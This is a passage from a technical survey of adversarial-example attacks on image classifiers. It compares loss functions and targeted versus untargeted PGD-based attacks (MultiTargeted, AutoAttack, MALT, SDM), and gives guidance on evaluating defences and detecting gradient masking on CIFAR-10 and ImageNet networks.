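T-MIFPE was a stronger attack than cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 networks and weaker by 0.01 points on the remaining one. It also beat the margin loss on all but the neural-level-sets network, where the two were almost equal. On CIFAR-10 it was never more than 0.2 points better than plain MIFPE, so the theory behind $t^*$ adds little in practice. DLR was weaker than the plain margin loss on all 30 networks, which is consistent with its tendency to push the second and third classes apart.

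Yu and colleagues take T-MIFPE's gains over cross-entropy as evidence that rounding errors are cross-entropy's central weakness. Rounding errors explain the neural-level-sets result but probably not the rest. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.1 points more than the margin loss, which has no tiny numbers to round. A likelier reason is that T-MIFPE spreads its push over several wrong classes.

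A repaired loss can also show that saturation is absent. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, trained four networks together on adversarial examples and averaged their probabilities. They worried that the softmax in each network might be hiding gradients, so they attacked the logits with a margin loss. Accuracy under attack was 49.7%, compared with 48.7% for a version that averaged logits and had no softmax. That version was also 1.2 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the small difference may be unrelated to masking.

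### When the runner-up is the wrong class to follow

The margin loss gave a weaker attack than cross-entropy on 12 of Yu and colleagues' 30 networks, by at most 0.97 points (on YOPO and MMA). In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) found a similar gap on YOPO, where PGD left 47.44% accuracy with the margin loss and 46.28% with cross-entropy.

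They illustrate how the margin loss can fail with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes:

$$z_1 = 0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - 0.01x_2, \quad z_3 = -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2$$

The attack starts at (−0.45, −0.8), where the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.105, −0.442 and −0.488. Class 1 is correct and class 2 is the runner-up, but the boundary with class 3 is closer, at a distance of 0.50 compared with 0.72 for class 2. The original $L_2$ budget of 0.4 is too small for any attack to succeed, so the budget here is 0.6. With the margin loss, the attack moves straight towards class 2 and gets stuck at the edge of the budget, where class 2 is still the runner-up. With cross-entropy, it pushes towards both wrong classes and reaches class 3 on the second step, as does MIFPE. An attack that targeted class 3 would need one step.

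A different three-class example, given earlier, defeated cross-entropy but not the margin loss. Antoniou and colleagues therefore combine losses in one run of PGD, using cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and either the margin loss or DLR for the last 50. On 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks, switching to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than 100 steps of cross-entropy or the margin loss alone, whichever did better. They report a gain of 1.39 points for switching to DLR, but they compare it only with cross-entropy and DLR alone. The gain over the best of all three losses is 1.09 points.

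Most of the gain comes from the two losses failing on different images. When Antoniou and colleagues ran each loss separately for 50 steps and counted an image as broken if either succeeded, accuracy was 0.77 points lower than with the better loss alone. Starting the second loss from the first one's result lowered accuracy by the remaining 0.28 points. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than starting with the margin loss on every network, perhaps because cross-entropy leaves several wrong classes as possible targets before the attack settles on one. Combining the margin loss with DLR brought almost no benefit.

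### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss can also mislead an attack that follows the right class. Its gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true logit:

$$\nabla_x M = \nabla_x z_r + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

Here $r$ is the runner-up class. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the true logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1. The margin grows at a rate of 2, so the attack brightens the pixel, even though this also lowers the runner-up's logit, which the attack is meant to raise. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) call gradients imbalanced when one term of the margin swamps the other and sends the attack in a poor direction.

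The combined gradient is still correct at the starting point, and in a linear network it would stay correct. The attack goes wrong when the slopes change as the input moves. In the paper's one-input example, the attacker starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction. The true logit's steeper slope sends the attack to +2, where the classification is still correct, but the network misclassifies the input at −2.

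They tested this on CIFAR-10 by running the same 20-step attack with different losses. Raising only the runner-up's logit worked less well than the full margin loss on a network with standard adversarial training, as one would expect from dropping half of the loss, but it worked better on four other defences.

Their margin decomposition attack, MD, uses this finding. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it follows only one of the two terms, switching terms at each restart, then follows the full margin loss. Its first steps are large, up to twice the budget. On six of 17 defended networks, MD lowered accuracy by over 2 points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks, and on three of those six by 5.3 to 6.4 points more. They later extended the test to 24 defences and found 11 affected to some degree.

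The gains over plain PGD with cross-entropy were much larger. A network trained by adversarial interpolation, which mixes images and labels, had 73.1% accuracy under PGD and 45.1% under MD. Running PGD for 400 steps from 100 starting points still left accuracy at 70.7% on a sample of 1,000 images. Arithmetic error probably does not explain the difference, because the MD losses also improved SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Its success rate on this network rose from 24.8% to 40.3%.

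Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a common cause, and Naseer and colleagues also linked it to gradient masking. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2% but lowered accuracy under MD from 44.7% to 44.5%. The apparent improvement was therefore an artefact of PGD being the weaker attack.

Antoniou and colleagues dispute this explanation. Their alternating attack uses only losses with several logit terms, all of which could suffer from imbalance, yet it beat MD on 13 of 15 networks, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. They suggest that MD works because it switches losses during a run. But their 15 networks included none of the six defences on which MD had made the largest difference. Ma and colleagues also ran MD without its second stage on the adversarial interpolation network, so each run followed a single term throughout.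 This left 45.7% accuracy, close to the full attack's 45.1%. On that network at least, following a single term seems to matter more than switching.

### How much a target still adds

Ma and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the loss from that of the target. They ran both the plain margin loss and MD untargeted and also with a separate run towards each class. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

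| Defence | Margin, untargeted | Margin, each class | MD, untargeted | MD, each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.5 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.5 |
| TRADES | 55.1 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1 | 66.3 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.5 | 57.5 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| Feature scattering | 69.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 36.7 |

In the first two rows, changing the loss or choosing targets is enough on its own, and doing both adds almost nothing. On the adversarial interpolation network, changing the loss alone lowered accuracy by 28 points, while choosing targets alone lowered it by 7. Adding targets to the changed loss lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points, so an untargeted attack with a repaired loss doesn't always find every adversarial example that a targeted attack can.

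These comparisons are imperfect because the attacks targeting each class used ten times as many steps per picture as the untargeted ones, and MD also used larger steps than the plain margin attack. None of the networks is a standard example of loss saturation.

Where saturation is the problem, a repaired untargeted loss recovers nearly all of the targeted advantage. With two classes it recovers all of it, because the targeted and untargeted gradients point in the same direction. On the neural-level-sets network, T-MIFPE closed 99% of the gap between cross-entropy and AutoAttack. It closed between 80% and 98% on 13 of Yu and colleagues' other 14 CIFAR-10 networks, but only 8% on the remaining one, MMA, which is one of the six defences that Ma and colleagues found to have imbalanced gradients. AutoAttack also benefits from extra steps and a gradient-free attack, so these figures may understate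 how much of the targeted advantage T-MIFPE recovers.

None of these studies isolates the two factors directly. That would require attacking a saturated network, such as a distilled one with ten classes, using cross-entropy and a loss that doesn't saturate, each with and without a target. All four attacks would need the same number of steps and the same step sizes. Yu and colleagues come close by proposing a targeted version of T-MIFPE, but they never ran it.

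## Attacking every class in turn

An untargeted attack can fail even when none of its gradients has vanished. The linear example from Antoniou and colleagues showed that the margin loss can lead an attack towards a runner-up class that it cannot reach within the perturbation budget, even though it could reach another class. Running the attack once for each wrong class avoids this, because one of the runs will target the reachable class.

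### A wrong turning in one dimension

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. They give no numbers, but the following logits behave in the same way. Class 0 is the true class, and the attacker may change the input by any amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1:

$$z_0 = 2, \qquad z_1 = 1.5\,\delta, \qquad z_2 = -3\,\delta$$

At $\delta = 1$ the logits are 2, 1.5 and −3, so the prediction is still correct. At $\delta = -1$ they are 2, −1.5 and 3, and the classifier predicts class 2. The attacker can therefore reach class 2 by moving $\delta$ below −0.67, but cannot reach class 1.

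An untargeted attack with the margin loss fails from half of all starting points. If it starts to the right of zero, class 1 is the runner-up and its logit rises with $\delta$, so the attack moves right and gets stuck at the limit. If it starts to the left, class 2 is the runner-up and the attack succeeds. With two random restarts, the chance of success is $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. Cross-entropy does slightly better with these numbers because it moves left from any start below 0.15, which raises the chance of success with two restarts to 82%.

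A run aimed at class 2 increases $z_2 - z_0$, which slopes the same way everywhere, so it succeeds from any starting point. Attacking both wrong classes in turn therefore always succeeds. All the slopes in this example have ordinary size, so the advantage does not come from saturation.

More random restarts would also help, but sometimes only slowly. In a second example from Gowal and colleagues, the reachable class is the runner-up on only a small part of the interval, and two restarts succeed 25% of the time. At that rate, an attacker needs 16 restarts for a 90% chance of success.

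### The MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues turn this into an attack called MultiTargeted:

1. Choose a wrong class $t$ and a random starting point within the budget.
2. Take a fixed number of PGD steps that increase the logit difference $z_t - z_y$.
3. After each step, check the label. Keep the picture if the network gives it any wrong label, even one other than $t$.
4. Repeat with the next wrong class until every class has had a turn, then go round again if there is time.

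MultiTargeted is still an untargeted attack, because any misclassification is a success, but its loss targets a particular class, which changes at each restart. An ordinary untargeted attack with the same number of restarts uses the same loss for all of them.

### When it is certain to work

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best possible attack if the set $S$ of allowed pictures is convex and the logits are linear functions of the pixels throughout $S$. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the sets defined by $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets do. Under these conditions, one run per wrong class is enough to find the picture in $S$ with the largest margin.

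The proof rests on the fact that two maximisations can change places:

$$\max_{x' \in S}\ \max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\ \max_{x' \in S}\,(z_t - z_y)$$

The left side is the largest margin loss within the budget. MultiTargeted computes the right side by finding the largest logit difference for each class and keeping the largest of these. Each logit difference is linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum lower than its global maximum. Enough gradient steps will therefore reach the maximum from any starting point.

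The margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, so its graph is shaped like a valley, as in the one-dimensional example. An attack that climbs out of it may take the side that ends lower. Cross-entropy has the same problem in a linear network.

In a curved network, a single logit difference can have several peaks too, so the guarantee no longer holds. Gowal and colleagues show that either attack can then do better. In the next example, again with one input, the margin loss does better. The values change linearly between the columns.

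| $\delta$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 logit minus true logit | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Class 2 logit minus true logit | −2.5 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose every run starts at −0.8. The run aimed at class 1 moves right to 0 and stops there, with the label still correct. The difference for class 2 increases to the left, so the run aimed at class 2 moves to −1 and gets stuck. The run that uses the margin loss first increases the difference for class 1 until it reaches 0, where class 2 becomes the runner-up. It then increases the difference for class 2 by moving right until the label changes. Switching classes during a run can make the attack succeed or fail, depending on the network.

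### A million random classifiers

Gowal and colleagues generated a million random one-input linear classifiers to measure how often an untargeted attack moves in the wrong direction. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, started from an input of 0 and allowed changes of up to 1. They counted only cases where some allowed change would alter the label.

With three classes and two restarts, the untargeted attack succeeded in 96.16% of these cases. It failed only when a single wrong class was reachable, and even then it succeeded 92.39% of the time. These rates imply that about half the vulnerable classifiers had only one reachable wrong class. MultiTargeted succeeded every time, as the theorem guarantees.

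The 92.39% is well above the 75% of the worked example because, in many random classifiers, moving the input in one direction raises the scores of both wrong classes relative to the true one, so the attack cannot go the wrong way. The untargeted attack became less reliable as the number of reachable classes fell. Gowal and colleagues observe that good classifiers typically have few reachable classes, so the attack is most likely to fail on the networks that testers most want to measure accurately.

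### Results on trained networks in 2019

Gowal and colleagues then compared the two attacks on well-known defended networks. Each attack got the same number of gradient steps per picture, 180,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million for handwritten digits. The table shows robust accuracy. The last column counts a picture as broken if either attack, or a mixture of the two, succeeded.

| Network | $L_\infty$ budget | Untargeted | MultiTargeted | All combined |
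|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, MultiTargeted made the first network misclassify 46 more pictures than the untargeted attack did, and the second network 63 more. On the digits, it caused 22 fewer misclassifications. The comparison slightly favours the untargeted attack, because Gowal and colleagues tuned that attack's loss, step size and optimiser for each network but used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted.

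The CIFAR-10 differences are small, but extra computation alone did not remove them. On the Mądry network, MultiTargeted with one restart per class was stronger than the untargeted attack with hundreds of restarts, by which point more restarts no longer helped. Apparently, for some images, very few starting points lead an untargeted attack to the reachable class.

### Why the order reverses on digits

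The digit classifier is too nonlinear for the theorem to be a good guide. To measure nonlinearity, Gowal and colleagues computed the gradient of each logit at 100 random points within the budget around each of ten test pictures. In a linear network, a logit's gradient would be the same at all 100 points. The gradients were more spread out in the large digit classifiers than in the CIFAR-10 networks, where they mostly lay along a few directions. The larger budget for digits probably contributes as well, since a linear approximation gets worse with distance and 0.3 is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

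In a curved network, each run needs a good starting point to succeed, even if it aims at the right class. With equal computation, MultiTargeted must divide its starting points among nine classes. A second test on digits shows the effect. It gave the untargeted attack 180 starting points and MultiTargeted either 20 per class, for the same total, or 180 per class.

| Digit classifier | Untargeted, 180 starts | MultiTargeted, 20 per class | MultiTargeted, 180 per class |
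|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

On the two larger networks, MultiTargeted needed nine times as much computation to be equally strong. On the small network, which behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted was stronger with equal computation.

### The cost of a thousand classes

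Attacking every wrong class is practical when there are nine, but ImageNet has 999. At 100 steps per class, attacking them all takes 99,900 steps per image, compared with 100 for one untargeted run. Most attackers therefore target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

A few classes are often enough. On three ImageNet networks, Gowal and colleagues found MultiTargeted stronger than an equally long untargeted attack even when it tried only the top two. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured what a shorter list costs in success rate and saves in time, compared with trying every wrong class:

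| Classes tried | Success kept, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Success kept, CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 99.13% | 33.58% | 99.49% | 3.11% |
| Top 5 | 99.78% | 55.72% | 99.82% | 5.07% |

Their attack also stops at the first success, so an image that easily fools the classifier needs only one run. With both savings, trying the top three classes took 76% less time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Like MultiTargeted, the attack increases the plain logit difference.

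If an attack on all classes fools half the pictures, an attack that keeps 99.13% of that success misses about another 0.4% of the test set. This loss is nearly as large as MultiTargeted's advantage over the untargeted attack on the Mądry network.

### Targeted APGD and targeted FAB

AutoAttack, the standard package mentioned earlier, contains two targeted attacks, each of which tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) builds one of them on Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best picture so far.

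Targeted APGD uses a targeted version of the DLR loss:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The untargeted loss divides by $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$. If the targeted loss did the same, the ratio would be exactly −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth largest logits in the denominator prevents this.

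Dividing the logit difference, as targeted DLR does, still seems to weaken the attack. Gao and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with several targeted losses on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The plain logit difference fooled the network on 5,219 images and targeted DLR on 5,078. Only two images were misclassified under DLR alone.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted label. At each step it treats the network as linear, so the boundary between the true class and each wrong class becomes a flat surface, and it uses these surfaces to calculate the next step. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which means 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. Targeted FAB uses only the boundary with one chosen class, so the computation per step no longer depends on the number of classes.

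Croce and Hein compared the targeted versions of APGD and FAB with the untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases and targeted FAB in 29 of 32. The comparison is uneven, since the untargeted attacks had five restarts and the targeted ones nine runs, but some of the gaps are probably too large for four extra runs to explain. On a network trained by adversarial interpolation, robust accuracy was 49.40% under untargeted APGD and 37.54% under targeted APGD. On a network trained with MMA, the figures were 50.26% and 41.74%. Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients in both of these defences.

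Outside the digit networks, targeted APGD did worse than the untargeted version on only one network, whose output jumps as the input changes. That network's gradients are a poor guide for any label, and the gradient-free Square attack was much stronger there. On digits, targeted APGD was weaker than its untargeted version on six of nine networks, and targeted FAB was weaker on eight. Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions because Square was stronger than both on digits.

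### Ranking classes by distance

The class with the highest wrong logit isn't always the closest. Suppose the true logit leads class A by 4 and class B by 6. If the gap to A can shrink by at most 2 per unit of $L_2$ distance and the gap to B by at most 6, then B is 1 unit away and A is 2, even though A has the higher logit.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by this estimated distance instead:

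$$\text{estimated distance to } t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t) \rVert}$$

For a linear classifier and an $L_2$ budget, the estimate is exact. The lemma in the MALT paper leaves out the biases and has a sign error, both corrected here. MALT computes the estimate for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD on the nearest nine. Computing it for all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave the same robust accuracy on the one network tested.

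The MALT experiments used only $L_\infty$ budgets. With these budgets, the exact divisor for a linear network is the sum of the absolute slopes, as the earlier example of a distant boundary showed. A ranking that used this sum might therefore do better.

On nine defended networks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on eight of them it succeeded on a few more. Robust accuracy was lower than under AutoAttack by at most 0.07 percentage points on CIFAR-100 (seven images out of 10,000) and 0.06 on ImageNet (three out of 5,000). In two of the new successes, the target classes had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so an attack limited to the top nine would not have tried them.

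The gain in speed was much larger. MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues count the forward and backward passes through the network that each attack needs for a picture that resists everything:

| Part | Passes |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack: untargeted APGD | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted APGD, nine classes | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: targeted FAB, nine classes | 2,727 |
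| AutoAttack: Square | 5,000 |
| **AutoAttack, total** | **9,727** |
| MALT: ranking 100 classes | 100 |
| MALT: targeted APGD, nine classes | 1,800 |
| **MALT, total** | **1,900** |

The new ranking saves no time by itself, since it adds 100 passes to targeted APGD. MALT is faster than AutoAttack because it omits AutoAttack's other three parts. Its better choice of classes allowed it to omit them without losing any successes on these networks. Dropping the gradient-free Square attack would be riskier on a network with masked gradients.

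The ranking also relies on the network being nearly linear between the original picture and the adversarial one. Melamed and colleagues found that the gradients changed very little along random directions but noticeably more along adversarial ones. The logits were also less linear for the picture whose successful target ranked 52nd, and they suspect that the network is generally less linear around pictures that are hard to attack. If so, the estimate is least accurate on hard pictures, where a good ranking matters most.

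### Do the strongest attacks still use targets?

Several recent attacks come close to AutoAttack's results without targeting a specific class. Like T-MIFPE, the rescaled untargeted loss from 2025, they change how much weight the attack gives each class. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe one of them, the probability margin attack, in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. It increases $q_r - q_y$, the runner-up's probability minus the true class's. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result on all 29 defended networks they tested, in about 3% of the running time.

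They then paired it with 16 other attacks, one at a time, on ten CIFAR-10 networks. APGD aimed at nine classes in turn was the best partner on every network, although it also used more steps than most of the alternatives. The pair beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. So targeting classes in turn worked on some pictures where even a strong untargeted attack failed.

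The probability margin would be a poor choice against a distilled network. Xie and colleagues show that its gradient combines the two cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla_x (q_r - q_y) = q_y\,\nabla_x L(x,y) - q_r\,\nabla_x L(x,r)$$

When the network is almost certain of the true label, the untargeted gradient in the first term is nearly zero, and the second term is nearly zero because it multiplies the targeted gradient by the tiny factor $q_r$. With logits of 200, 0 and −20, both terms round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Xie and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks, which are usually much less confident.

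*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) presented another untargeted attack, sequential difference maximization. The attack first lowers the true class's probability. Later stages lower the probabilities of other classes one rank at a time, which leaves more for the leading wrong class, and then the whole cycle repeats. The attack's losses also use raw probabilities, so extreme classifier confidence should weaken it too.

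On eight adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, and it used 15 to 20% of the computation. SDM did slightly better on the two networks with standard adversarial training and worse on the other six. On ImageNet, the researchers ran AutoAttack on only one network because it took 111.92 hours on a single graphics processor, while SDM took 3.12 hours. AutoAttack fooled that network on 70.52% of pictures and SDM on 70.31%.

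As with the probability margin attack, a combination did best. When Liu and colleagues replaced APGD with SDM in AutoAttack and kept FAB and Square, the average success rate was 0.41 points higher than with the original package. They did not test SDM together with targeted APGD, so it is unclear how many more images would have been misclassified if the combination had also tried a list of target classes.

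Researchers still evaluate defences with the targeted attacks from 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack with targeted APGD and targeted FAB on 1,024 images per network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it was much less effective on the networks it tested.

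## What this means for testing a defence

Someone testing a defence should use the untargeted goal, because a defence has failed if an attacker can produce any wrong label. They should run attacks with both untargeted and targeted losses, because each finds adversarial examples that the other misses. The defence fails on a picture if any run makes the network misclassify it, including a targeted run that reaches a wrong class other than its target.

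### Counting the worst result for each picture

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on five pictures that the network classifies correctly:

| Picture | Untargeted loss | Targeted loss, each class in turn | Gradient-free attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| B | Holds | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| C | Broken | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| D | Holds | Holds | Broken | Broken |
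| E | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| **Robust accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **80%** | **20%** |

The strongest single attacks leave 60% accuracy, but only picture E withstands all three. To write this as a formula, let $r_{ia}$ be 1 if picture $i$ withstands attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then for $n$ pictures

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_a r_{ia} \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ia}$$

The left side is the accuracy when a picture counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, and the right side is the accuracy under the best single attack. They are equal only if one attack breaks every picture that the others break.

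Adding more attacks cannot make a deterministic network look weaker than it is, because the tester can feed each adversarial example back to the network and check the label. The 20% is still an upper bound, since a fourth attack might fool the network on picture E.

On real networks, combining attacks can break substantially more pictures than the best single attack. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks in AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with bilateral adversarial training. The best single attack left 29.10% accuracy and the four together left 26.93%, a difference of 217 pictures out of 10,000. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference was only 24 pictures.

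Networks with built-in randomness need a different rule because they can misclassify a picture once by chance. Croce and Hein run each attacked picture through such a network five times and use the attack that does better on average for that picture.

### What attack papers and defence papers report

Forcing a classifier to give a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so targeted success is stronger evidence that an attack works, while a defence is better tested against untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 attack paper therefore reported how often ImageNet networks gave the target label, as well as the networks' remaining accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 paper also presented attacks, but it used the untargeted goal because they wanted to show future designers how to test their own defences.

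A defence paper makes its own task easier if it follows the convention in attack papers of using only targeted attacks. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow did this in 2018 with adversarial logit pairing, a defence for ImageNet classifiers. They trained on targeted adversarial examples, citing advice from Athalye and colleagues to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, and tried to show robustness only to targeted attacks. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye replied in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the advice was for evaluating attacks, not for training a network or showing that a defence is secure.

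### Testing with untargeted cross-entropy alone

Croce and Hein's results show how misleading it can be to test with a single loss. They attacked four CIFAR-10 networks with their self-adjusting version of PGD, and the table gives the robust accuracy in per cent for each loss.

| Defence | Cross-entropy, untargeted | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
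| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 44.50 | 41.16 | 40.22 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |

The first network had no robustness, but a tester who used only cross-entropy would conclude that it was almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered pictures, where it scored 93.52%. The network probably comes from a defence, also by Pang and colleagues, that replaces cross-entropy with another loss during training. Tramèr and colleagues broke that defence by attacking the loss it had been trained with, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. Their initial hypothesis for any defence that changes the training loss is that softmax cross-entropy will be a poor loss for attacking it.

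The untargeted DLR loss reduced the first network's accuracy to 0.49%, so the attack didn't need a target. On the adversarial interpolation network, changing the loss lowered accuracy by 22 points and adding targets lowered it by another 12. The cross-entropy attack ran once per picture and the untargeted DLR attack ran five times, but four extra runs would not lower the first network's accuracy from 89% to almost zero if the original loss had a usable gradient.

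### Testing with random targets alone

Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to a picture and to an adversarial version of it. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. When Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released network with random targets, it classified only 0.6% of pictures correctly and gave the attacker's target label to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

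The main change in the new attack was the number of steps. It also used random targets, so these results do not show that random targets were the main problem. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the designers' own test code reduced accuracy significantly, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000. Plots of the loss around test pictures suggested that the defence sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, so gradient descent took longer to reach an adversarial example that still existed. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network, but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

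Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) were less critical in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which need less computation and were proposed in the same paper as adversarial logit pairing, only made adversarial examples harder to find. Adversarial logit pairing itself might provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its designers had claimed.

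Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example, where the attack's settings mattered more than whether it was targeted. A defence that trains several networks to disagree with one another had 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' ten-step attack. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack succeeded on the remaining inputs. A tester should therefore make sure that each attack has converged before comparing losses.

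An ImageNet network built by Cihang Xie and colleagues in 2018 better illustrates the problem with random targets. They added blocks to a standard network, ResNet-152, to remove noise from its internal features. The modified network was more robust to random targeted attacks than a similar network without the blocks. Gowal and colleagues tested both networks with a perturbation limit of 16 brightness levels, counting any wrong class as a successful attack. The denoising network still looked more robust under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted, which targets chosen wrong classes in turn.

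Gowal and colleagues suggest that the attacker can reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network, which would explain all three results. Suppose an attacker can reach 40 of the 999 wrong classes on the plain network and 20 on the denoising network. Random targets then succeed on about 4% of pictures for the plain network and 2% for the denoising network, so the denoising network looks twice as hard to attack. An ordinary untargeted attack is also more likely to aim for an unreachable class when fewer classes are reachable. But an untargeted attack needs only one reachable class to succeed, so an attack that tries the reachable classes breaks both networks equally often.

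Both measurements can be correct. Someone worried about an attacker who needs one particular label might reasonably prefer the denoising network, but its resistance to that attacker doesn't show that it also resists one who will accept any wrong label.

### Checks for masked gradients

Before trusting a high robust accuracy, a tester can run several checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | What a bad result suggests | What a good result leaves open |
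|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures with a gradient of exactly zero | Zero for the true label only: loss saturation. Zero for every label: a step without a useful derivative, or a loss computed from rounded probabilities | Gradients that are nonzero but misleading |
| Lead of the true logit over the others | In 32-bit arithmetic, cross-entropy loses the true-class entry above about 17 and all entries above about 88 | Masking between the pixels and the logits |
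| Targeted and untargeted success | Many more successes with targets: the untargeted loss is a poor guide | Masking that affects every label |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy above chance at a very large budget: the attack is failing | Failure at the smaller budget |
| Gradient-free and transfer attacks | More successes than gradient attacks: the gradients are probably masked | Adversarial examples that all the attacks miss |

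Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy on the network trained with neural level sets and counted the zeros in the input gradients. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The tester should also compute the gradient for a wrong label, since a zero gradient for the true label doesn't show whether the problem is in the loss or in an earlier step.

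Finding few zero gradients is weak evidence that the gradients work, because rounding that removes only the true-class entry can leave nonzero gradients with the wrong sign. A large lead for the true logit is a sign of this problem, and measuring it takes one pass through the network per picture. But masking can still occur elsewhere when the lead is small, as it did in the networks trained with label smoothing.

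A fair comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks gives both the same number of steps and restarts and counts any wrong label as a success. If the targeted attack does better, also running an untargeted attack with a margin loss helps to identify why. If this attack does as well as the targeted one, the problem was probably saturation. If only the targeted runs succeed, the untargeted attack was probably following the wrong class.

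Targeted and untargeted attacks can have equal success rates because both fail for the same reason, as they did against the front end that Boytsov and colleagues studied.

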